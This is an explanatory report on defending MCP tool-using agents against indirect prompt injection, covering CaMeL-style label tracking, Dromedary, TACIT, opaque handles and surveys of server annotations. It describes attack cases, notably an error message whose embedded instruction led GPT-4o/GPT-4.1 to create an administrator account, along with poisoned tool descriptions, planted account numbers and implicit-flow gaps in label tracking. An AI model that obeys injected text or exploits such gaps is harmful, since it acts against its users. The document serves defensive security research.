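# Using capability-tracking interpreters with Model Context Protocol tools

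## What does a capability-tracking interpreter need to know about a tool?

A capability-tracking interpreter runs programs that a language model writes, and records where each value in them came from and who may read it. Before a program calls an outside tool, such as one that sends an email or moves money, the interpreter checks the records for the values going into the call. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to decide. Researchers designed these interpreters as a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads makes it act against its user.

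Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open protocol, led by Anthropic, with a standard interface between language models and outside data and tools. Anyone can write an MCP server and offer tools through it, so an application may call third-party functions written by people its developers have no relationship with. If the interpreter has wrong or incomplete information about those functions, its checks can fail.

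### Prompt injection

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces prompt injection to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, natural language. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, where an attacker plants it in a webpage, email or document that the model reads during a task. Capability tracking addresses indirect injection and treats the user's own request as trusted.

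An attacker can do harm in two ways. The first is to plant a sentence that changes which tools the agent calls, for example by making it send an outsider an email the user never asked for. The second is to supply a value that the agent uses while doing what the user asked. In Girrens and Wang's example, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that carries the attacker's account number, and the money goes to the attacker. This second attack needs no hostile instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions won't detect it.

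Developers can also train models to resist injected instructions, or mark untrusted text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that such defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. An interpreter instead enforces its rules outside the model.

### How CaMeL runs a request

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and never sees untrusted text while another reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which adds a checking stage to CaMeL, explains that this split protects the choice of tool calls, but an attacker can still manipulate the data that goes into a correctly chosen call. CaMeL therefore adds labels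 to the data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder of tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

1. The planner model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the email.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself. It stores each result in a variable, with a label attached, and does not show the result to the planner.
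3. Where the program needs a fact out of free text, it calls the quarantined model like an ordinary function, passing in the text and the type of answer it wants. Here the type is an email address. The quarantined model has no tools, so an injected instruction can change the address that comes back and nothing else.
4. Before every tool call the interpreter runs a policy. In CaMeL a policy is a Python function that receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny with a reason.

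A shortened program for the request might look like this:

```
inbox = get_received_emails()
latest = inbox[-1]
bob = query_ai_assistant("Find Bob's address: " + latest.body, EmailStr)
send_email(recipients=[bob], subject="Reminder", body="We meet tomorrow.")
```

Nothing in the email can add a fifth line. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of an `if` runs, but it cannot create a branch that the planner did not write. Restrictions on the language help the interpreter track the data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's Python has no user-defined or recursive functions, and that the tracking needs a custom interpreter.

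CaMeL's capabilities are tags on data, and "label" is the plainer name for them. The word "capability" can mislead because elsewhere in computer security it often means a permission to act. *ToolFence* (2026) uses it in roughly that way, for an authorization that covers a particular tool, effect, set of parameters and budget.

The first step assumes that tool descriptions can be trusted, which matters for MCP because third-party servers write their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity in terms of a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information, including tool descriptions. Girrens and Wang treat tool names, descriptions and schemas as a separate route of attack, because a malicious description can bias the planner before any tool has run. Their system has an optional mode in which the planner never sees the installed tools. One stage works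 out abstract tools from the request alone, the planner uses these to write the plan, and a later stage matches them to real tools. Failed matches were the main limit on this mode in their tests. Without a similar safeguard, a person has to vet the descriptions before the planner reads them.

### How labels combine

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give CaMeL's label a formal definition. It is a pair (S, R), where S is the set of sources that have influenced the value and R is the set of readers who may receive it. When a program computes a new value from two old ones, the interpreter unites the sources and intersects the readers:

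(S₁, R₁) ⊔ (S₂, R₂) = (S₁ ∪ S₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

A value with no recorded sources and no restriction on its readers is at the bottom of the order. The subject line "Reminder" in the program above is one example, because the planner wrote it from the user's request. Every combination either leaves a label unchanged or makes it stricter.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the reader half of the rule with an email example. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet entitled to see them, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Alex tells an agent to answer his unanswered mail. A reply that draws on both messages has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent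 the reply. The rule therefore prevents leaks that a well-meaning agent could cause without an attacker's involvement.

A derived value's sources are the union of its inputs' sources, so no source is ever dropped. If a policy counts the received-mail tool as untrusted, then an address that the quarantined model extracts from a message is also untrusted, as is any string later built from that address, no matter how many steps later. Nikolaou and colleagues get the same effect by giving each variable one of four trust levels (trusted, user, untrusted, or output of the quarantined model). A derived value takes the lowest level among its inputs, and the quarantined model's output ranks lower than raw tool output.

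Combining values can only tighten their labels, so a legitimate task that needs a looser label requires a separate operation. Garby and colleagues provide `endorse`, which explicitly marks a value as more trustworthy than its history implies and is visible to anyone reviewing the program. Without it, an error in the first label persists. If the interpreter labels a tool's output too strictly, it will block harmless calls later; if it labels the output too loosely, every later check will rely on false information. The interpreter cannot work out those first labels from the program, because they depend on facts about the tool.

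Labels have to follow decisions as well as data. A program that sends a fixed message only when an account balance exceeds some threshold reveals, by sending it, that the balance is above the threshold. Garby and colleagues explain that CaMeL catches this case because it applies the condition's label to everything inside the branch. CaMeL misses a less direct version. In outline, a program sets a flag to true, then resets it to false in a branch that runs only when the balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the branch and never tightens the flag's label, so the flag stays public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker whose text never reaches the planner has no direct way to make it write such a program, so the gap matters more if a hostile tool description can reach the planner.

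Writing the policy at the end of the chain also requires facts about the tool. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent whose `send_money` tool has a rule that the recipient must carry a clean label and be among the permitted readers of the amount, the subject and the date. Writing that rule required knowing that the tool sends something out, which argument names the recipient, and that the other arguments travel with the payment. Girrens and Wang observe that rules written for individual tools can express constraints that simply comparing labels cannot. However, the security of the whole system then depends on each rule being correct and complete.

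### Bob's address, from an email and from a contacts list

Microsoft's *Dromedary* is an experimental reimplementation of CaMeL that takes its tools from MCP servers. Its planner writes Python, and its interpreter tracks which MCP tool each value came from and which tool it goes to. A special tool called `query_ai_assistant` lets the program query a quarantined model. The demonstration uses the request about Bob.

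On the first attempt, the user asks for the address in the last email. The planner writes essentially the program shown above, and the interpreter runs it up to the final line, where the policy blocks the call with the message "Cannot send email to address from untrusted source 'get_received_emails'" and suggests a contacts search instead. The call passed the type check because an attacker's address is still a valid email address, and the policy blocks it only because of the address's origin.

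The user then asks the agent to find the address by searching for Bob Wilson. The new program calls `search_contacts_by_name`, takes the first match, reads its `email` field and passes that to `send_email` with the same subject and body as before. This time the policy accepts the recipient, and the program sends the reminder.

The demonstration contains no attack. The user explicitly asked for the address in the email, and as far as anyone can tell it was Bob's. The interpreter cannot distinguish an honest address from a planted one, so it refuses both, and a user who wanted the honest one has to rephrase the request. The second result also depends on a programmer's judgement that contacts are safe. Microsoft's policy accepts contacts because the programmer wrote the names of the search tools into it. If the contacts list filled itself automatically from incoming mail, the same rule would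 let a planted address through.

A different policy reverses the first result. Garby and colleagues ran a similar program on an inbox where the last email contained an injected request to cancel the meeting. Their `send_email` rule required the subject and body to be trusted, but not the recipient. The interpreter sent the correct reminder to an address that the quarantined model had extracted from the hostile email. The injected text could not alter the message's content, but Garby and colleagues state that this guarantee does not cover the recipient. The two rules protect different arguments of the same tool, and an interpreter cannot choose between them from the tool's name and parameters.

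Microsoft warns against using Dromedary in production. It lacks full role-based access control, which would determine what each person may do. The interpreter still needs to become fast and robust, and its developer suggests rewriting it in Rust. The policies are hard-coded in Python, with a plan to move them to Rego, a language for writing such rules. Dromedary shows that MCP tools can run under a CaMeL-style interpreter when a programmer knows the tools in advance, but it doesn't provide a way to handle a server that nobody has studied.

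### What an MCP server declares

Model Context Protocol (2025) sets out an architecture of hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs one or more clients, each of which connects to a server that offers tools.

The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. To use a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates this with a weather tool that takes a location, "New York", and returns a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions. A result may also include structured content, with the temperature as a number in its own field. Changes in the current revision, of 28 July 2026, include removing protocol-level sessions and allowing structured content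 to be any value in JSON, a common text format for structured data (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The protocol's schema, the formal definition of its messages in Model Context Protocol, requires only two things of a tool definition:

- a `name`;
- an `inputSchema`, which describes the arguments the tool accepts.

Everything else is optional. A server may add a display title, icons and a description in plain language. It may add an `outputSchema` that declares the fields and types of the result; a server that does so must return structured results that fit, and clients should check them. It may fill in `_meta`, a free space for metadata under any key that follows the naming rules. And it may include annotations, among them four hints about behaviour:

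| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond adding things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

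The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. The defaults are the worst case, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, and reaches the outside world. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog distinguishes `openWorldHint` from the other three hints, which mostly help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. `openWorldHint` is also relevant to the tool's output, since anything fetched from outside may contain untrusted content.

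The hints are not binding, so a server's operator can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Under the Model Context Protocol schema, clients should therefore never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Many servers omit annotations entirely.

Even accurate hints would do little to distinguish the two tools in Bob's case. Reading mail and searching contacts both leave the environment unchanged, so `readOnlyHint` would be true for both. Only `openWorldHint` could separate them, and a careful author might well set it to false for both, reasoning that each tool contacts only the user's own mail system, even though strangers write the contents of an inbox. If the author sets no hints, both tools get the same defaults, and a policy based on those defaults would refuse Bob's address from either tool.

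The interpreter can record which connection a value arrived through without relying on information from the server, because its own client made the call. It should record this using its own identifier for the server, since two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. According to Model Context Protocol, the name a server gives for itself may not be unique, and the protocol does not verify it.

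Microsoft built a gateway, a program that sits between clients and servers and adds labels to tools that have none. To add a new server, someone has to supply three things for every tool: an output schema, a function that computes the labels of the result from the labels of the arguments, and a policy. MCP has a standard field for the output schema. The function and the policy could go in `_meta`, but an ordinary client ignores keys it does not recognise, and proposals for standard trust and sensitivity fields are still open.

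The table sets each of the interpreter's needs against the MCP fields that come closest to meeting it.

| What the interpreter needs | Closest MCP field | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source: which tool and server produced a value | `name`, with the client's own identifier for the server; `outputSchema`, if present, separates the fields of a result | Where the server itself got the data |
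| Trust: whether outsiders can influence the result | `openWorldHint`, in part | Who wrote the content; any difference between one field and another |
| Readers: who may receive the result | None. An `audience` annotation on content distinguishes only "user" from "assistant" | The people, groups or services with access |
| Side effects: what a call changes or sends out | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint`, `idempotentHint`, and `openWorldHint` for outside contact | Which argument names the recipient, and which arguments the recipient will see |
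| Policy: when to allow, block or refer a call | None. `_meta` could hold a rule for clients that recognise the key | The rule itself, and a reason to trust its author |

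## How can MCP tools be turned into functions that an interpreter controls?

An MCP tool definition already has most of the parts of a function declaration. The tool's name becomes the function's name, the input schema gives the parameters, and the output schema, if the server supplies one, gives the return type. Suppose a contacts server offers this tool:

```
{
  "name": "find_contact",
  "inputSchema":  { "type": "object",
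                    "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
                    "required": ["name"] },
  "outputSchema": { "type": "object",
                    "properties": { "name":  { "type": "string" },
                                    "email": { "type": "string" } },
                    "required": ["name", "email"] }
}
```

A short generator program can turn it into Python:

```
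@dataclass
class Contact:
    name: str
    email: str

def find_contact(name: str) -> Contact:
    reply = client.call_tool("find_contact", {"name": name})
    return Contact(**reply.structured_content)
```

The function is a stub, meaning it only forwards the call to the server and unpacks the answer. A set of these stubs is a code interface, which lets a model write a program that calls several tools instead of requesting them one at a time. Anthropic and Cloudflare built code interfaces mainly to save tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text. Their designs also provide much of what a capability-tracking interpreter needs.

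### Anthropic's and Cloudflare's designs

In ordinary tool use, the client puts every tool definition and every result into the model's context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, gives the example of a user who wants a meeting transcript downloaded from Google Drive and attached to a sales lead in Salesforce, a customer database. The model reads the transcript as the result of the first call, then writes it all out again as an argument of the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and a model may make mistakes when it copies a long text.

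Anthropic's alternative presents each server as a folder and each tool as a file containing a typed function. The model lists the folders, opens the two files it needs and writes a program along these lines:

```
transcript = google_drive.get_document(document_id)
salesforce.update_record(lead_id, notes=transcript.content)
```

The transcript passes from a variable into the next call without entering the model's context. Anthropic puts token use at 2,000 with this method and 150,000 without it, a reduction of 98.7%. Those figures compare reading two definitions with loading the definitions of every connected tool in advance, so the reduction would be much smaller for an agent with few tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* later reported that definitions and results can sometimes take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads a request.

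Cloudflare had published a similar design in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than they make tool calls because their training data contains a lot of real code but only contrived tool calls. Cloudflare's software fetches an MCP server's schema, generates a TypeScript interface from it and gives the model a single tool, which runs code. The code runs in an isolate, a lightweight sandbox that starts in a few milliseconds and has no internet access. When the program calls a tool, the call goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which adds the access key and forwards the request to the server. The model never handles the key, so it cannot write a program that leaks it. The generated interface mostly describes the types of inputs, and the sample that Varda and Pai print declares the contents of every output as `any`.

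Carey's *Code Mode*, a February 2026 Cloudflare post with the same main title, describes a version that runs the code on the server side. Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, and the new MCP server covers all of them with two tools. `search` runs the model's code over the API's specification to find relevant endpoints, and `execute` runs code that calls them. The two tool definitions take about 1,000 tokens. By Carey's figures, an equivalent server with a separate tool for each endpoint would take 1.17 million tokens, more than the context windows of the most advanced models at the time could hold.

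The two-tool version saves the most tokens but gives a client-side interpreter the least control. The interpreter receives one call to `execute`, with a block of JavaScript as its argument. It cannot label the values inside that block separately, and a policy for `execute` would have to cover everything from listing firewall rules to changing them. *DADL* (2026), which proposes a language for describing tool libraries, also notes that once `search` and `execute` replace many tools, nothing outside the runtime can set permissions for a particular tool. Cloudflare's server lets users choose which permissions to grant when they connect, but those permissions limit what the session can do regardless of what data it has read.

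Client-side code interfaces avoid this problem by keeping one function per tool. A Cloudflare portal combines several MCP servers behind one address, and code mode is now on by default in all portals, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026). The portal generates a typed method for every tool on those servers but exposes only a single code tool to the client. An interpreter would therefore have to run inside the portal to see the separate calls.

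### Why a code interface suits enforcement

Software can follow data through a program. In the two-line program above, a variable holds the transcript, so an interpreter can attach a label to that variable and check the label at the next call. When a model reads the transcript and writes it out again, software can't reliably trace the copy to the original, because any part of the context may have influenced any word of the output.

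The stubs also route every tool call through one place. Cloudflare's *Codemode*, the documentation for its code-mode library, describes an object inside the sandbox that intercepts each tool call and sends it to the host. Direct network requests fail by default, so a program cannot bypass a check on the host unless it breaks out of the sandbox. Girrens and Wang get the same property from SPA's plan language, which has six kinds of step. Only the tool step can access anything external or cause external side effects.

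Code makes tool calls harder to inspect in advance. *DADL* points out that in ordinary MCP, a client or gateway can examine each call against a fixed schema and approve it before anything runs. With a code interface, the model submits a whole program. Each call inside it still passes an access check, but an injected instruction can have more influence over the sequence of calls. Access checks that examine calls one at a time do not catch a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

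### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox limits which files, hosts and functions a program can reach, but it does not record where a value came from. In the Salesforce example, the sandbox permits both reading the transcript and updating the lead, but whether the update is acceptable may depend on whether the people who can open the lead are entitled to read the transcript. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* makes this point with an agent that reads a private file through one permitted call and sends it to a cloud-hosted model through another. The leak is the flow of data from the first call to the second, which happens inside the sandbox.

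In Cloudflare's library, the host receives a tool call's arguments as plain values. If a program calls `sendEmail`, for example, the host gets the address as a string. The string is the same whether the program took it from the user's contacts or from a stranger's message, so a policy on the host can't depend on where the address came from.

Turning a code interface into a capability-tracking interpreter takes several additions:

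- The runtime has to combine labels whenever the program combines values. An ordinary JavaScript engine joins two strings without any such step, so developers need their own interpreter or must rewrite the program to track labels as it runs.
- The language has to be small enough to track completely. Each extra feature is another way for data to move, and a function such as `eval`, which runs text as code, would let tool output become part of the program. Willison explains CaMeL's choice of a locked-down subset of Python partly by the fact that every available model writes Python well.
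- Exceptions have to pass on labels, as branches do. If a lookup fails only when a customer has no account, the code that handles the failure reveals whether the account exists.
- Each stub has to run a policy before it forwards a call, and label the result afterwards.
- The planner must not see the results. In Anthropic's and Cloudflare's designs, the model that writes the next program reads whatever the last one printed, so an injected instruction in that output can shape the new program.

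With these additions, the stub for `find_contact` would look roughly like this:

```
def find_contact(name):                 # name holds a value and its label
    require_allowed("contacts/find_contact", [name], branch_label())
    reply = client.call_tool("find_contact", {"name": name.value})
    label = result_label("contacts/find_contact", name.label, branch_label())
    return with_label(reply.structured_content, label)
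```

A generator can write everything here except the rules behind `require_allowed` and `result_label`, which depend on facts about the tool that the two schemas don't contain. Microsoft's Dromedary works this way, with hand-written policies. If a policy refers some calls to a person, the runtime must also be able to pause. Cloudflare's library cannot yet pause, and it leaves out any tool that requires approval.

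### Efficiency and attacks in a study of ten servers

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of using MCP, calling tools one at a time and writing programs, on the same tasks. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, all of which are now old. The tasks used ten servers from MCP-Bench, a benchmark built on real MCP servers, with tools for things like weather, unit conversion, Wikipedia and Reddit. Twenty tasks needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three.

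Across all the models, agents that wrote programs used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than agents that called tools one at a time, and the token savings grew with the number of servers. Agents calling tools one at a time often needed dozens of turns for a task that a program handled in one turn. Three judges based on GPT-4o gave the two methods similar task-completion scores in most settings.

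Programs scored lower on some of the three-server tasks, usually because the model's overall plan had a mistake, such as a missing branch. An agent that sees each result can detect the mistake and change the plan. The step-by-step method also sometimes did better on open-ended reading tasks with Wikipedia and Reddit, where the right next step depends on what the last page contained. Such tasks should be even harder for a CaMeL-style planner because, unlike the agents in this study, it cannot read a failed program's output before writing another.

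Felendler and colleagues also list sixteen classes of attack on agents that write code. Four use text that the model reads while finding tools or planning: file names, tool metadata, retrieved text and error messages. Three more turn tool output into something the program executes, such as part of a database query. Another three corrupt returned results, for example with a false statement of the user's permissions. The remaining six are types of damage that hostile code can do when it runs, such as stealing data or trying to escape the sandbox.

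The researchers carried out four attacks against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using a database server they had built. In one, the user asked who had access to a certain door. The tool that describes the database returned a correct description and then raised an error, and the error message contained an instruction to create an administrator account. The client passed the message to the model so that it could repair its program. The repaired program created the account, granted it access and then ran the user's query, all inside the sandbox.

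Labels alone would not have stopped this attack. The model wrote the new account's name into the repaired program as a constant, and an interpreter labels constants from the planner as trusted, on the assumption that the planner has read only trusted text. Once an error message reaches the planner, that assumption is false and every later label may be wrong. The interpreter therefore has to withhold error text from the planner, as it does tool results, but it can report a line number and an error category that it generates itself. Even then, whoever controls a hostile tool can choose when it fails, and so has some influence over which repair the planner tries.

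Felendler and colleagues classify this attack as exclusive to code execution because ordinary MCP treats errors as feedback and does not execute them. This seems to overstate the difference, since an ordinary agent also reads the feedback and could act on it in its next call. Code execution adds an automatic repair loop, which gives the attacker repeated attempts with no person involved between them.

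Another attack shows a different limit. A tool that should have returned Emma's door key returned John's, and the program went on to list John's doors as hers. An interpreter would correctly label the key as coming from that tool, but the label wouldn't show whether it was the right key. If the policy trusted the tool, the wrong answer would pass.

The researchers defended against the attacks with a sandbox, a check of the code before it runs, and language models that look for instructions in tool descriptions, results and error messages. This combination blocked all four attacks in every trial. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about the defences, and a model that judges text can be fooled.

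### TACIT: checking the program before it runs

CaMeL detects forbidden flows when the program is about to make the call, whereas TACIT, the system introduced in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, checks for them before the program starts. The agent writes code in Scala 3, whose compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. In TACIT, a capability is an object that gives access to something, such as a file or a network host, rather than a tag on data as in CaMeL.

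Sensitive data reaches the program inside a container called `Classified`. The program can transform the contents with an operation called `map`, but the compiler accepts only functions that use no capabilities:

```
secret.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
secret.map(text => report.write(text))   // rejected: uses the file "report"
```

The second line never runs. The first line produces another `Classified` value, so a number computed from a secret stays protected. A program that needs a summary of a secret document can send it to a separate trusted model, which returns the summary as a `Classified` value. If the program prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the contents, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

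These guarantees fail if a program can hide a capability from the compiler, so TACIT compiles agents' code in a safe mode that forbids unchecked type conversions, runtime reflection and similar features. Safe mode cannot forbid exceptions, since dividing by zero or running out of memory can raise one almost anywhere. TACIT instead converts exceptions into ordinary failure values, which a program can put in a `Classified` container like any other data.

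TACIT is an MCP server. An existing client such as Claude Code connects to it without modification and sends Scala code as the argument of a tool call. The server runs the code only if it compiles. To add other tools, a developer writes a facade, a set of typed Scala methods that mirror the tools' JSON schemas one for one. The facades for an airline and a shop in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, took a few hundred lines each, on top of about 1,000 lines of reusable code. The schemas supply the types, but a person has to decide which results should be returned as `Classified`. The client must also route its tool calls through TACIT, because the compiler can't check calls that the client makes directly to other servers.

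In the main safety test, two models worked on a software project with a directory of secrets. They faced 120 combinations of a user task and an injection attack, plus 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. When the secrets were in `Classified` containers, neither model leaked any. Without the containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of the trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Protection did not reduce the number of user tasks completed. Claude completed 99.2% with the containers and 83.3% without them, although the researchers think their limits on time and turns may partly explain the lower figure.

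Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did making ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, the success rates of three models were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. MiniMax M2.5 fixed slightly fewer of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, 41.7% with Scala against 43.3% with tool calls. At most 8% of the τ²-bench programs needed a retry after a compiler error, and the models usually fixed those in one or two attempts.

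The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks with injected instructions, and compared it with the published results for CaMeL. Each system had one successful attack in 1,926 trials across two models. In TACIT's case, the agent booked the correct hotel, but the benchmark's text matching counted the attack as successful because the agent quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* calls the two systems comparably useful, but the figures vary widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

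### Checking before execution compared with tracking during it

A compile-time check can reject a bad program before it runs, whereas CaMeL may block a program's fourth call after the first three have already changed something. The compiler's check also covers every input the program might receive and every branch, including those a particular run skips. This avoids the problem of labels that fail to change when the interpreter skips a branch. The compiler's error messages depend on the program's text and types and contain no tool output, so the agent can read them safely and try again.

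Unlike CaMeL, TACIT also allows recursion and user-defined functions. It can do this because each function's type specifies what the function may use and the compiler can check each function separately.

Tracking during execution has an advantage over compile-time checking when a decision depends on facts known only once the program runs. For example, the readers of an email are the people named on that message, so a compiler can't list them in advance. TACIT as described has a single category of classified data and no reader sets.

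TACIT also concentrates on secrecy. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* states that untrusted content can still influence TACIT's agent, which reads ordinary tool results and then decides what to do. TACIT only ensures that the resulting code stays within its capabilities. If the agent may send email to anyone, a program that takes Bob's address from a hostile message and sends an email to it would compile. An interpreter that tracks where data comes from can block that call, as Dromedary does.

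The paper's own criticism of runtime tracking is that labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as text. CaMeL's planner does not see tool results while it plans, so this criticism applies mainly to conversations with several turns, where an answer printed in one turn becomes part of the context for the next. TACIT's classified values keep their containers from turn to turn. The two methods can be combined, and the paper suggests attaching runtime checks to the operations that capabilities allow.

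### Returning handles in place of plaintext

Another option is to hide the sensitive value from the model and give the model an opaque handle, an identifier that reveals nothing about the value. The model can pass the handle to another tool, and the runtime substitutes the real value if the transfer is allowed. This works with agents that call tools one at a time instead of writing programs. Anthropic suggests a version for personal data, in which the client replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before they reach the model, then restores the real data when the model passes the placeholders to another tool. The placeholders only hide the data from the model, so developers have to add rules about which tools may receive it.

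*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests handles on real MCP servers in an isolated network. When a tool reads a classified note, the runtime returns a handle that the agent cannot open. To move the note, the agent requests an explicit transfer, and the runtime checks who owns the handle, whether the handle is still valid, and whether the destination accepts that kind of data. Liu compares handles with two simpler controls. Per-call grants check only whether the agent may use a given tool on a given target. After the agent reads something sensitive, a session budget blocks certain destinations for the rest of the session.

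| What the agent tried to do | Per-call grants | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file it had no grant for | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret to a destination it may use for other data | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
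| Send a secret it already knew in plaintext | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret whose label was missing or wrong | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Handles stopped the leak without blocking the unrelated note, as tracking individual values should. Liu got the same outcomes from two separately built controllers with the same handle interface, so the benefit does not depend on one architecture.

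A handle, like a variable in a CaMeL program, lets the model refer to a value it has not seen. CaMeL's interpreter can also derive new values from a variable, and it labels each one. For example, it can take a field from a record, join two strings or ask the quarantined model to find an address in a message. A handle alone only allows the whole value to be moved, unless the runtime offers further operations and labels their results too. Sealing a value can also block legitimate requests. In a separate test, Liu's runtime refused such a request to display a classified note. TACIT avoids this problem with its separate output to the user's terminal.

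The leak of known plaintext occurs because the runtime has no record of a secret that reached the agent by another route. A full interpreter makes this less likely by running every tool call itself, though it also treats whatever is in the user's request as trusted. Neither the controls in Liu's test nor an interpreter can compensate for a missing or wrong label on the original data.

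## How much do real MCP servers declare, and who can supply the rest?

In two 2026 studies of MCP servers, most tools lacked the optional fields that help an interpreter set its first labels.

### Two counts of output schemas and annotations

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. Every tool had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 234 (12.6%) had an output schema and 325 (17.5%) had annotations. They chose the servers by searching GitHub for projects that mention MCP, ranking them by stars and screening them by hand. They excluded lists of servers, development frameworks, client-side agents and projects that generate their tool definitions at runtime.

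In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) sampled servers at random rather than by popularity. The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026, of which 7,258 were active, ran on the user's machine and came from npm, the main package library for JavaScript. Afsar drew 400 of these 7,258 and tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials.

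Only 195 servers started. Another 150 failed during the opening exchange of messages, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. Of these servers, 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and one had no tools. An earlier run, which Afsar did not release, found four servers that annotated only some of their tools, so partial annotation is rare but probably exists.

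Shi and colleagues found annotations on 17.5% of the tools in popular servers, while Afsar found them on 41.2% of the tools in a random sample. Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, because Afsar also tested a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers and found annotations on even more of their tools, 58.5%.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues gathered their vulnerability reports in February 2026. If they collected the tool definitions at about the same time, server developers had another six months to add annotations before Afsar's test. The samples also cover different software, since Afsar's contains only npm packages.

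Large servers make both percentages less stable than the number of tools suggests. The biggest server in Afsar's sample offered 300 tools, almost 11% of the total, while the median server offered eight. Because servers annotate either all of their tools or none, that server's author could move the overall rate by almost 11 points with one decision. Measured by server instead of by tool, the annotation rate in the random draw was 37%.

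Neither sample represents everything a company might connect to. Afsar's excludes servers that run only remotely, which made up half the registry in August, and the 53 that needed credentials. Servers that need credentials often hold private data, so these are the servers where an interpreter most needs to know who may read the data.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) provides a larger count, covering the definitions of 98,291 tools collected in July from reachable remote servers in the registry. `destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those were also declared read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint was informative for only 12.9% of all the tools. Excluding one publisher lowers the share of tools with the meaningless pairing from 52.8% to 26.0%.

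### Whether the declarations are true

All three counts show what servers declare, but not whether the declarations are accurate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients vet tools before a model sees them and disable those that don't match their declarations.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared tools' declarations with their behaviour for 33 popular projects. The researchers judged from each tool's name, description and schema whether it might contact outside services, then ran some of the tools and looked for signs of network use.

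| Network use | Projects |
|---|---|
| Declared and observed | 5 |
| Declared but not observed | 14 |
| Observed but not declared | 4 |
| Neither | 10 |

The 14 declarations in the second row may still be correct, because a short test may never reach the code that uses the network. The four in the third row matter more for security. In one, a tool that seemed to deal only with desktop configuration tried to connect to an outside host. A policy based on the tool's description would have let private data into a call that could send it elsewhere. Tan and colleagues caution that they may have misclassified some of these cases.

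Free-text descriptions rarely supply what the annotations leave out. Shi and colleagues found that 65% of tool descriptions stated just the tool's basic function, and only 7% included any security restriction or guidance on misuse.

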